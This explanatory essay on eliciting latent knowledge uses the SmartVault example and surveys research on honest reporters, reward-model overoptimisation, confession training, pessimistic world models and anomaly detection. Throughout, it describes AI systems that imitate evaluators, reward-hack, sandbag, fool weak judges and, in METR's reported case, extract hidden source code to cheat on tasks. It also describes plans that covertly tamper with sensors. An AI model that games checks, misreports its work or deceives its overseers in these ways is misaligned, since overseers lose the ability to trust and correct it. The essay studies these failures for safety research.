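Selecting reporters for continuity works only if similar activations represent similar situations. The predictor might store its knowledge as a list of sentences, where inserting the word "not" changes few activations but reverses the meaning. A direct translator's answers would then change more abruptly than a simulator's. Engineers could ask for a smoother representation, but ARC doubts that one always exists, and sometimes the correct answer does change abruptly. For example, a ball that rolls slightly faster may clear a ridge instead of rolling back. ARC found no measure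 of continuity on which the translator reliably does better. Its counterexample depends on how the predictor represents the world, which experiments on real predictors could investigate.

People could apply a similar test to the plans themselves. Slightly changing a covert plan might expose the tampering, for example by making the false picture show something impossible. But this test would miss plans that fail completely after any change. In an extreme case, the vault could first install a device that cuts power to its motors unless the next 50,000 actions match a stored code. Every altered version of the plan would then stop before it tampered with anything.

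Christiano and colleagues consider a looser check, in which people compare the reporter's answers across many nearly identical situations. If the reporter reports tampering only when the tampering is visible, people may suspect that it is imitating them. A simulator could avoid this suspicion by giving consistent answers across all the situations people might compare. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists and that it might sometimes take little computation. They also say that their argument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check may give the translator a large advantage.

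### What Friedl and colleagues prove

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize part of this argument. They represent training as a causal influence diagram, a graph of chance events, decisions and rewards in which arrows show what affects or informs what. The developers cannot observe some variables, such as where the diamond is, so the reward can depend only on an evaluator's best guess about them.

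They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model of the world. In one of their examples, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. An agent is robustly capable if it acts in the best-scoring way however the probabilities in its environment shift.

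Their first theorem gives conditions under which honesty and truthfulness coincide. It relies on earlier work by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who showed that an agent can perform almost perfectly under a wide range of shifts only if its model of what causes what is almost correct. If the information available to such an agent also determines the answer, and the agent is sufficiently capable, it will assign more than half of its probability to the correct answer. Its best guess is then always correct, so rewarding true answers would reward honest ones.

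The other two theorems concern evaluators who make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that answers with the evaluator's best guess an evaluation simulator, a more general term for a human simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose a person labels 10,000 videos and gets 20 wrong, always because of the same reflection on the glass. An agent that has learned how the person misreads the reflection scores higher than a direct translator, which loses marks on those 20 videos. If the 20 mistakes were random, no agent could predict them, and the truth could still be the best answer.

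The impossibility theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In the proof, a reward for true answers and a reward for matching the evaluator favour the same behaviour throughout training, and favour different behaviour only where the evaluator is wrong. A training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

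The theorem shows only that this may happen, not that it is likely. It depends largely on the assumption of indifference, since a method that might return any agent with a perfect score might obviously return a bad one. Engineers who reward only behaviour cannot be certain of getting an honest agent. A method that looks inside the network and favours translators would not be indifferent, so the theorem doesn't rule out the repairs in ARC's contest, which face only ARC's less formal counterexamples.

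Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. This leaves out the problem of translating between very different concepts, which makes the translator so complicated in ARC's worst case. Their honest agent gives a single best guess rather than a probability, so the theorem does not directly cover a reporter that can answer "unsure". The proof should still extend to such a reporter, because two reporters can also express the same confidence throughout training and different confidence afterwards.

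### The case that training finds the translator

Training may still be unlikely to produce a human simulator, since a translator only has to look up what the predictor has already computed. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. That is high for a method that must work in every plausible situation, and a method that only has to work in practice should be easier to find.

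Christiano and colleagues see particular promise in penalising reporters for the computation they use. The penalty would favour the translator if the training questions required enough reasoning, because a human simulator has to do that reasoning itself. It is hard to be sure that the questions would require enough. Making them very hard may not help, because neither reporter could answer a question that depended on, for example, reading a message in an unbreakable code.

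Many machine-learning researchers hold the related view that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because preserving honesty takes only small changes. In one prizewinning proposal based on this idea, engineers would train a series of gradually stronger predictors and adapt the reporter a little at each stage. The first predictor would be so simple that translating its state is easier than simulating a person.

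In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) counterexample, a predictor acquires an entirely new way of predicting but gives it very little weight at first. The translator would need a new set of translations all at once, even though they hardly affect its score yet, and adding a human simulator for that part might be simpler. ARC expects the resulting reporter to translate some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate people for the rest. It would abstain sensibly on many plans, but a wide search would still tend to find the tampering plans for which it imitates people.

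## What do experiments show about learned evaluators and reporters?

Nobody has tested these arguments on a working SmartVault. The closest experiments use language models, with answers in place of plans. A reward model, which is a learned evaluator trained on comparisons between answers, scores each answer. In these experiments, selecting strongly enough for high scores makes an ordinary reward model unreliable. Caution reduces this problem and sometimes removes it, but it works much less well when the evaluators share an error.

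### The gold and the proxy

Measuring the damage directly would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy, the language model that writes the answers, against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

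They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected, much as the vault's planner picks from a list of candidates. In reinforcement learning, training shifts the policy itself towards answers the proxy scores highly. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a decline called overoptimisation.

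Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. For best-of-*n* sampling it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is its square root, the gold score follows the curve

*R(d) = d(α − βd)*

Here *R* is the gain over the starting policy, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve peaks at *d = α/(2β)*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. At the best of 60,000, the largest search Gao and colleagues ran, the gain would be down to about 0.66. They had chosen the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, so the larger search tested it beyond that range. For reinforcement learning, a similar curve with *β* log *d* in place of *βd* fitted better.

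One of their questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model scored it at 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy scored an answer about a tornado highest, at 0.90, but the gold model scored it at −0.34. Results for single questions are much noisier than the averages behind the curve, and for this riddle the gold score later recovered.

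The gold score would not have fallen if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score would then always raise the gold score, though by less than expected. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, a proxy might keep rewarding length after it stopped helping. Subtracting a few standard errors, which worked for random noise in Jin and colleagues' example, would not correct this kind of mistake.

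### How much search the labels can support

More labels make a proxy more robust, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. The achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data and *K* is the KL divergence allowed.

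The limit from *M* arises because, in their theoretical model, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers and give no information about any others. The best of 2*M* draws from a normal distribution is only about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above the average, and a wider search has no information with which to improve on that.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It also implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M* but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. If we ignore constants, the number of candidates worth searching grows at best in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a planner that checks a million plans would need hundreds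 of thousands of labels or more. This applies to labels that are correct or randomly noisy, not to labels that are wrong in a consistent direction.

### Ensembles and shared errors

The usual way to make a reward model cautious is to train several and lower the score when they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The invented scores below show how these rules differ, with half the variance as the penalty in the third.

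| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exploits one evaluator | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Exploits all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Of the first two answers, the average ranks the bad one higher, while both cautious rules rank the sound one higher. All three rules rank the third answer above both.

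In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation under either cautious rule. Final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75% higher when they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training data. The plain average did overoptimise with the mislabelled data. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance. These are good results, but the mislabelling was random, so it contained no pattern that all five models could learn.

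Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. These scored almost equally well on familiar data, but two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

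That disagreement made ensembles useful. On a summarisation task, the summaries picked by a single reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and it might have shared some of the errors because it was trained on the same preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a language model not trained on that data as the judge, they found more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning.

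Training against the ensemble also changed what the policies wrote. About 8% of the answers in the helpful-assistant data were lists, but after training, about half of the policy's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. When the aim was factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because this gives a summary fewer chances to be wrong. The ensemble did not prevent these changes because all its members scored them as improvements.

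Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the policy into regions where all the ensemble's members make the same extrapolation error, much as ten human simulators would all approve Plan E, the covert theft.

A different rule for combining the scores would not help. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules are all versions of one formula:

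*−c log E[exp(−r/c)]*

*E* is the expectation over the evaluator's distribution of scores *r*, and *c* sets the degree of caution. A very large *c* gives the average, a *c* close to zero gives the lowest score, and values in between give roughly the average minus the variance divided by 2*c*. If every member of an ensemble gives the same score, the formula returns that score whatever *c* is. Hahami and colleagues point out that an ordinary reward model gives a single score and so has no principled measure of its uncertainty.

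Disagreement among people can also serve as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that discounts a reward when either the ensemble's members or the human annotators disagree. The method cut reward hacking (behaviour that exploits the evaluator's errors) by 93.6% in grid worlds, which are small artificial environments. But covert tampering would give the annotators no reason to disagree.

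### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach is to penalise answers for being unusual, even if every evaluator scores them highly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small second network to reproduce part of a reward model's internal state on typical answers. The second network tends to make larger errors on unusual answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of its error from the reward. This has the same form as the rule *s − u*, with an estimate of unfamiliarity in place of a proven error bound.

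The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best search size and then at 512 candidates, the widest search. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BBH-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
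| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty nearly eliminates overoptimisation. On BBH-Hard it prevents a collapse, but accuracy still falls by more than a third. More surprisingly, the last column shows that on the two unfamiliar tasks, the system did best when it picked the most typical answer without using the reward model. Much of the penalty's benefit may therefore come from avoiding odd answers, which works when the policy's ordinary answers are fairly good. In the vault, a penalty like this would lower Plan C's score, because Plan C uses a new kind of defence. It might not lower Plan E's score if the evaluator's only input is the video, because the video looks ordinary.

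An earlier method, tested in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), limits how far the whole distribution of selected answers can move from the policy's own. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, including the good ones. Caution at one stage may also make a later stage worse, though the evidence is weak. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report more reward hacking after more conservative initial training, but they compared only three settings and interpret their measure of the damage inconsistently.

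### When the labels themselves are wrong

The gold-and-proxy experiments measure how closely an evaluator matches its labeller, so a proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would be a complete success. In the vault, a reporter that perfectly matched the people who label its training cases would be a human simulator. The error that matters for Plan E is the gap between the labellers' judgments and the truth, which these experiments don't measure.

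Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out this second kind of error, but their riddle contains a small example of it. From 30,000 answers, the proxy picked one about a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, slightly higher than the sponge answer, so the pothole was the better answer by the experiment's own standard.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, but this doesn't remove the problem, because people can be wrong too. Yu and colleagues had a true standard because their questions have known answers, but people could check those answers. A closer test would need a fact that the researchers know and the labeller cannot see. Benchmarks for detecting tampering try to provide such facts.

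The policies in these experiments were also fairly weak. Gao and colleagues did not think theirs could deliberately manipulate an evaluator, and warned that their curves may not hold for systems that can.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes something closer to a reporter. After a model gives its main answer, it is prompted to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a programming test can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn another for reporting that it cheated.

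The confession comes from the same network as the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the confession can draw on the internal activations behind the answer, including reasoning that the model never wrote down. ARC's reporter has similar access to the predictor's state.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have left 22% of its misbehaviour unreported. OpenAI found that most of the missed cases came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

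The obvious objection is that training rewards confessions the judge accepts as true, and the judge has no labels for what really happened. The model could then learn to predict what the judge will accept instead of reporting on itself, as in Friedl and colleagues' theorem about evaluators whose mistakes can be learned.

One experiment tested the objection fairly directly. OpenAI used a weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions on tasks that required sentences of particular lengths. The judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to exploit this by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting bad answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

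Barak and colleagues explain this with an example. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false story might also work 50% of the time, but telling the truth is easy, and it earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time. A judge that cannot count reliably can still check a single sentence if the confession points to it.

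The result depends on whether the judge can verify the truth once somebody has pointed it out. Suppose covert tampering leaves the footage looking perfect, so the judge accepts "the diamond is safe" 95% of the time and a true report of the theft only 30% of the time. Training would then favour the false report. Barak and colleagues argue that deliberate misbehaviour should be easy to prove, since the model can show how it did it. That seems right for a hacked programming test, but it is less clear for a plan with hundreds of actuator movements that nobody can follow.

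Their follow-up results included one apparent setback of this sort. Training seemed to make the confessions worse on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Most of the failures were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers, which are easier to check than the reason for them, but did not say that it gave them to avoid a score that would block its deployment.

Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer every question honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Confessions come after the main answer, so OpenAI presents them as a way to monitor misbehaviour rather than prevent it. But the vault would need the report before it carried out the plan.

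### How to count cheating

Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task did not allow. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up.

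| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. Discarding the doubtful attempts is a little like abstaining, and here it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, since a successful cheat that it missed would count as a success in all three.

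METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

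## What if the predictor itself is wrong about the plan?

A perfect direct translator would report whatever the predictor's internal state implies, including the predictor's mistakes. In the earlier example with a million candidate plans for the vault, such a reporter would reject all 10,000 that tamper covertly, because the predictor's state shows the theft. Another 989,900 plans fail in other ways. Suppose the predictor wrongly represents 1 in 10,000 of these as leaving the diamond safe. The translator would then approve about 99 failing plans along with the 100 that work. The predictor is correct for 99.99% of all the plans, but about half of the approved plans lose the diamond.

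The predictor's most serious mistake is to overrate a bad plan, because the planner may then carry it out. When the predictor underrates a plan, the planner skips it and loses little as long as other good plans remain. The predictor overrates Plan F, which builds a second machine that takes the diamond. The predictor's state represents the second machine as harmless, so the translator outputs "yes".

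Engineers can eventually correct some of the predictor's flattering mistakes. If the second machine only carries the diamond off, the real footage will contradict the predicted video, and they can train the predictor on that footage, though too late to save this diamond. But if the second machine also doctors the camera, the footage will match the prediction, so training the predictor to match the footage won't correct its internal state, which is wrong about the room.

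### The Matrix and the Child AI

*Is ELK enough?* (2022) describes how a predictor could predict every sensor reading correctly and still lose track of the diamond. ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge. Adam Shimi wrote up the argument from joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles.

The first case is called the Matrix, like the film about people living in a simulation. A plan tampers with every sensor in a way that can't be detected from the readings, and from then on the sensors show what they would have shown if the vault had done nothing. Anything may happen in the building afterwards, as long as nothing undoes the tampering. In some of these plans a robber takes the diamond, and in others it stays put.

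We would expect a direct translator to answer "no" for the plans with a theft and "yes" for the rest. It can do this only if the predictor tracks two diamonds, the real one and the one in the false picture. But the real diamond no longer affects any sensor, so tracking it uses computation without improving any prediction. To save computation, the predictor could stop tracking the real diamond and reuse the same internal variable for the pictured one, which behaves as the real one would have if the vault had done nothing. The translator would then find only one diamond in the predictor's state, safely on its pedestal, and answer "yes" whatever the robber did.

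People should also be able to expose the problem by asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. The predictor can take this shortcut safely only if its state records that the sensors will stay cut off from the room, so the translator should answer that question correctly.

In the Child AI case, which Plan F simplifies, the plan builds an AI smarter than the predictor. That predictor could forecast only that the sensors will show an undisturbed vault, without tracking what happens after the child starts work, including whether the child tampers with anything. Its state might then contain no information about tampering, so the question that worked for the Matrix could get a wrong answer too. People would have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that could tamper with the sensors.

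Shimi worries that each case needs a more indirect question than the last, and that people might never know whether their list of questions was complete. He argues that lazy predictors are efficient and accurate enough that a worst-case analysis must include them, though he does not claim they are likely. He also grants that each case seems to have some question that exposes the problem.

A longer list of questions would help, but it would make the system more conservative than it looks. Asking whether a plan builds a machine that could tamper rules out every plan that builds a capable machine, including useful ones. The question also fails for Plan F, where the predictor is wrong about the machine itself. If a state represents the second machine as harmless, nothing in it would lead the translator to report that the machine could tamper.

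### Can a search exploit what nothing in the system knows?

The first comment under the post objects to the whole line of argument. The commenter grants that a translator may give false answers about things the AI does not know, but argues that the AI cannot use what it does not know to carry out a treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it is in a position to do harm. The commenter also asks how the child AI was built, and why the system that built it did not apply the same safety techniques to it.

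The objection holds for deliberate deception, because a system with no representation of the theft cannot time it or hide evidence of it from an unexpected inspector. But blind search can still find an error that nothing in the system represents. Somebody who tries every combination on a bicycle lock will open it without having known the code. Similarly, a brute-force planner submits plans to the predictor and keeps the ones that score well. If a plan scores well because of the predictor's mistake, the planner has exploited that mistake, although no part of the system represents it as one.

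The more specific commands it takes to trigger a predictor's mistake, the less likely a blind search is to find it. Suppose the vault has ten possible commands at each step, and the predictor fails to account for a jammed door when a plan starts with a certain run of four commands. A randomly chosen plan starts with that run 1 time in 10,000, so a million random plans will include about 100 that do. If the mistake required forty particular commands, the chance would be 1 in 10⁴⁰ per plan, and the search would almost certainly not find it.

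Building a working AI system surely takes more than four lucky commands, so a blind search is much more likely to find a jammed door than a plan like F. To find F, the planner must have learned to build machines, so it must have a good deal of information about the one it proposes. But it may still be unable to predict what the machine will do. This partly answers the commenter's question about safety techniques, since a planner could apply them only to a danger that it or its designers had recognised.

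Another participant asks whether Goodhart's curse falls on the predictor's own understanding instead if the reporter is conservative and translates correctly. The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests that it does. The person who replies disputes the premise, saying they had never pictured a planner that picks plans by the reporter's answers. They then raise a different danger, which they think would also arise if the planner drew up many plans and carried out one that the reporter approved.

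The danger comes from having a separate planner, because the predictor receives only the finished plan and not the planner's reasons for choosing it. The commenter compares this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit and hard to detect from the text alone. A student can copy a page from one of ten million books by opening only that book, but a reader who suspects copying and doesn't know the source may have to search all ten million.

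The vault could have the same problem. Suppose a skilled planner designs the second machine's software to take the diamond, then scrambles the code so thoroughly that recovering its purpose would take years of computation. The predictor receives every command that builds the machine but still cannot determine the machine's purpose. The claim that an AI cannot exploit what it does not know gives no protection here, because the knowledge of the theft is in the planner and the reporter reads only the predictor.

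### Putting the parts in one network

As a remedy, the same commenter proposes the shared network mentioned earlier, in which the predictor, planner and reporter are small heads and human ratings train the planning head. Most of the computation happens in the shared layers, so if the planner's reasons for choosing a plan are there, the reporter has access to them. To make this access more certain, engineers could also feed the planning head's activations, weights or outputs into the reporter.

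The planner can share layers with a predictor that needs the plan as input because the network can build the plan one action at a time. It takes in the actions chosen so far, starting with none, and the planning head proposes the next one.

The commenter also speculates that, in ARC's view, the predictor and reporter together would in theory have to be able to search through all the computations the planner might have done, and the number of these grows exponentially. In practice, on this view, shared weights or access to the planner's activations would give hints about which computation the planner actually did. In the plagiarism example, this is like letting the reader see the student's library record.

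After this exchange, Shimi describes his post as a hardness result for cases where people have no access to the planner. He agrees that his examples do not really apply when the reporter can read the planner. But ARC's report does not say that engineers need such access, so he thinks engineers must either ensure they can always train or observe the planner, or deal with the growing list of questions.

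He seems to concede too much. Sharing a network helps when the planner has information that the predictor lacks, but not when the whole network lacks it. Blind selection can then return, for example if engineers sample a million plans from the planning head and keep the one that the reporter rates highest. This would again pick out plans that the whole network misjudges.

Training the planning head is also a kind of search. Suppose the head sometimes proposes building a second machine, the network wrongly represents that machine as harmless, and the raters, who rely on the reporter, approve. Training then makes such proposals more common. After enough rounds, the planning head might regularly propose second machines because they scored well, without any layer representing what those machines do with the diamond. The raters could catch some of these errors by having some plans carried out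 in a test building and checking the results by hand, but they would catch only harm they could recognise.

### Pessimistic world models

Engineers can instead try to make the predictor predict worse outcomes for plans it is less certain about. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have studied ways to do this for years, because an agent limited to recorded data cannot test a doubtful prediction by trying it out. In the model-based version, the agent first learns a model of the world from the data and then plans or practises inside that model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, warns that the model may wrongly predict high rewards in situations the data do not cover.

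One remedy, from *MOPO* (2020), is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

*r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)*

Here *r(s, a)* is the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, *u(s, a)* estimates the model's error for that action, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The agent learns to maximise the penalised reward *r̃* inside the model. It can still enter a region where the estimated error is high if the predicted reward there is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

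*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) proposed changing the model itself, making it pessimistic about regions it doesn't know. In the usual form, any action whose outcome the model cannot predict reliably sends the agent to a terminal state, which it can never leave, with a large negative reward. For any policy, performance in the pessimistic model is then approximately a lower bound on performance in the real world.

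To see how these devices differ, suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a predicted reward of 10, and the third step is unfamiliar, with *u* = 0.4. If *λ* is 100, the penalty lowers the plan's total from 100 to 60. A terminal state with a reward of −100 instead ends the plan after the third step, so the total is 30 − 100 = −70. A good plan can still score well after a penalty for one doubtful step, but a terminal state also removes the rewards from all the later steps.

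A recent variant, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also sends the agent to a terminal state but gives that state a reward of zero. This is milder, and whether it deters the agent depends on the other rewards. If every ordinary step earned −10, because the task was to limit damage, an agent could increase its total reward by going straight to an unfamiliar state to end the episode.

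Both 2020 methods have theoretical guarantees. *MOPO* proves that its agent can do about as well as any policy that stays where the model's uncertainty is small, a result closely related to the lower-bound guarantee for cautious planners. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no method can have a better worst-case guarantee than theirs, apart from logarithmic factors, and they report results that matched or exceeded the best at the time on widely used benchmarks. More recently, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted the MOPO penalty to a learned model for controlling real robots. These results show that pessimism is practical, but they come from control tasks in which nobody was hiding anything from the sensors.

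MOPO's guarantee requires *u* to be at least as large as the model's true error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that nobody can calculate that error, because it depends on how the real world behaves, which is what the model is trained to predict. Engineers can only estimate a bound from the data.

In practice, researchers usually train several models and use a rule of thumb to estimate uncertainty. Many use disagreement between the models, which is meant to measure ignorance due to limited data rather than randomness in the world. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original MOPO experiments tried only a different rule, based on how much randomness the models predicted. Either rule can give a low estimate when all the models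 are confident and wrong in the same way, much as reward models in an ensemble can share an error.

### What pessimism does to Plans E and F

The table shows both devices applied to five of the vault's plans. The scores are out of 100 and come from the predicted video. As before, *λ* is 100, and any plan with *u* above 0.3 goes to the terminal state, which has a value of −100. For simplicity, each plan counts as a single step. All the numbers are invented.

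| Plan | The diamond | Score | *u* | With penalty | With terminal state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a steel door | Safe | 70 | 0.05 | 65 | 70 |
| B, works but nobody can follow it | Safe | 85 | 0.12 | 73 | 85 |
| C, a new kind of defence | Safe | 80 | 0.40 | 40 | −100 |
| E, covert tampering | Lost | 95 | 0.03 | 92 | 95 |
| F, a second machine | Lost | 97 | 0.60 | 37 | −100 |

Without caution, the planner chooses F. Both devices reject F, as intended, and treat C much like F, because a new defence is as unfamiliar as a new danger. But both then choose E.

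A stronger penalty would not help. E has a higher score and a lower uncertainty than B, so it stays ahead of B for every positive value of *λ*. Once *λ* passes about 214, the planner ranks A above B, but E remains first. In the earlier table for the lower-bound guarantee, E had an error bound of 97, which was large enough for the planner to reject it. That bound covered the gap between the score and what actually happened to the diamond. Here *u* covers only the predictor's error, and the predictor makes almost none for Plan E. It correctly predicts that somebody will put a perfect picture in front of the camera and that the video will show a diamond.

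These methods were not designed to catch that kind of failure. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that both MOPO and MOReL assume the reward is known, so only the behaviour of the world is uncertain. Plan E in the vault is nearly the reverse case, because the predictor is accurate about how events will unfold, but the score is based on a picture of the diamond instead of the diamond itself. The paper also analyses a version of MOReL that learns the reward from recorded examples. In the vault, people would label those examples after watching the footage, so covert tampering would fool them.

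A better predictor makes this worse. *MOPO* observes that if the model is perfect and its uncertainty is zero, the agent finds the best possible policy. In the vault, that means the best policy for producing good video. If engineers train the predictor on thousands of recordings of clumsy tampering, as ARC's proposed training does when a weak AI operates the vault, it gets better at forecasting what a screen in front of the camera will do. Its uncertainty about Plan E then falls, which lowers the penalty.

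A pessimistic predictor might still reject E if tampering were completely unfamiliar to it. Engineers could try to ensure this by removing every example of tampering from the training data and treating any interference with a camera as unfamiliar. The protection would then depend on gaps in the training data, and it would weaken if the predictor could infer the effect of a screen from what it had learned about walls and photographs.

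Pessimism might also fail on Plan F. In the Child AI case, the predictor is uncertain about what the child will do but confident about what the footage will show. Similarly, five chess players may disagree about Magnus Carlsen's next move and still agree that he will win. If engineers compare only the videos that five predictors forecast, they will see agreement and apply no penalty. They need to measure uncertainty about events in the room or about the plan itself, for example by noticing that no plan in the data built another machine.

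Comparing predictors is harder here than in standard offline reinforcement learning, where each record contains the situation, the action and the situation that followed. The vault's records contain only footage, so engineers would have to compare the predictors' internal representations, and different networks may represent the same room in very different ways. If all five predictors are lazy and have stopped tracking the real diamond, even a perfect comparison of their internal states will show the diamond on its pedestal in every one.

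When the comparison does work, a pessimistic predictor and a direct translator each catch problems the other can miss. The translator rejects E because the predictor's state shows the theft, and the pessimistic predictor rejects F because the second machine is unfamiliar. If the reporter is a human simulator, the pair still rejects F but approves E, since the prediction is accurate and the video would convince a person.

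## How would a planner accept only plans with a familiar explanation?

A planner that uses a pessimistic predictor accepts Plan E, the covert theft, because the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look good. A conservative planner could also check why it will look good. The diamond normally appears on camera because it is in the room, reflecting light into the lens. Under Plan E, it appears because a screen shows a film of it, and the planner could refuse the plan for that reason.

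In late 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a way to do this, which it called mechanistic anomaly detection. The idea came from ARC's 2021 report, whose top candidate for a solution was examining the "reasons" for consistency. Over the following year ARC shifted almost entirely to this approach.

Engineers would first collect trusted cases, in which the diamond looked safe on camera and almost always was safe. They would then find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in those cases. When the planner later proposes a plan whose predicted video shows a safe-looking diamond, the system checks whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction. If it doesn't, the system refuses the plan, without anyone having to work out what the plan would really have done.

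### What counts as an explanation

A safe-looking diamond is a very specific pattern of predictions across millions of pixels, in which the views from several cameras match and the diamond stays the same from one frame to the next. It doesn't help here to say that the predictor produces this pattern because engineers trained it to match reality, where diamonds behave this way, because its forecast for Plan E matches reality too.

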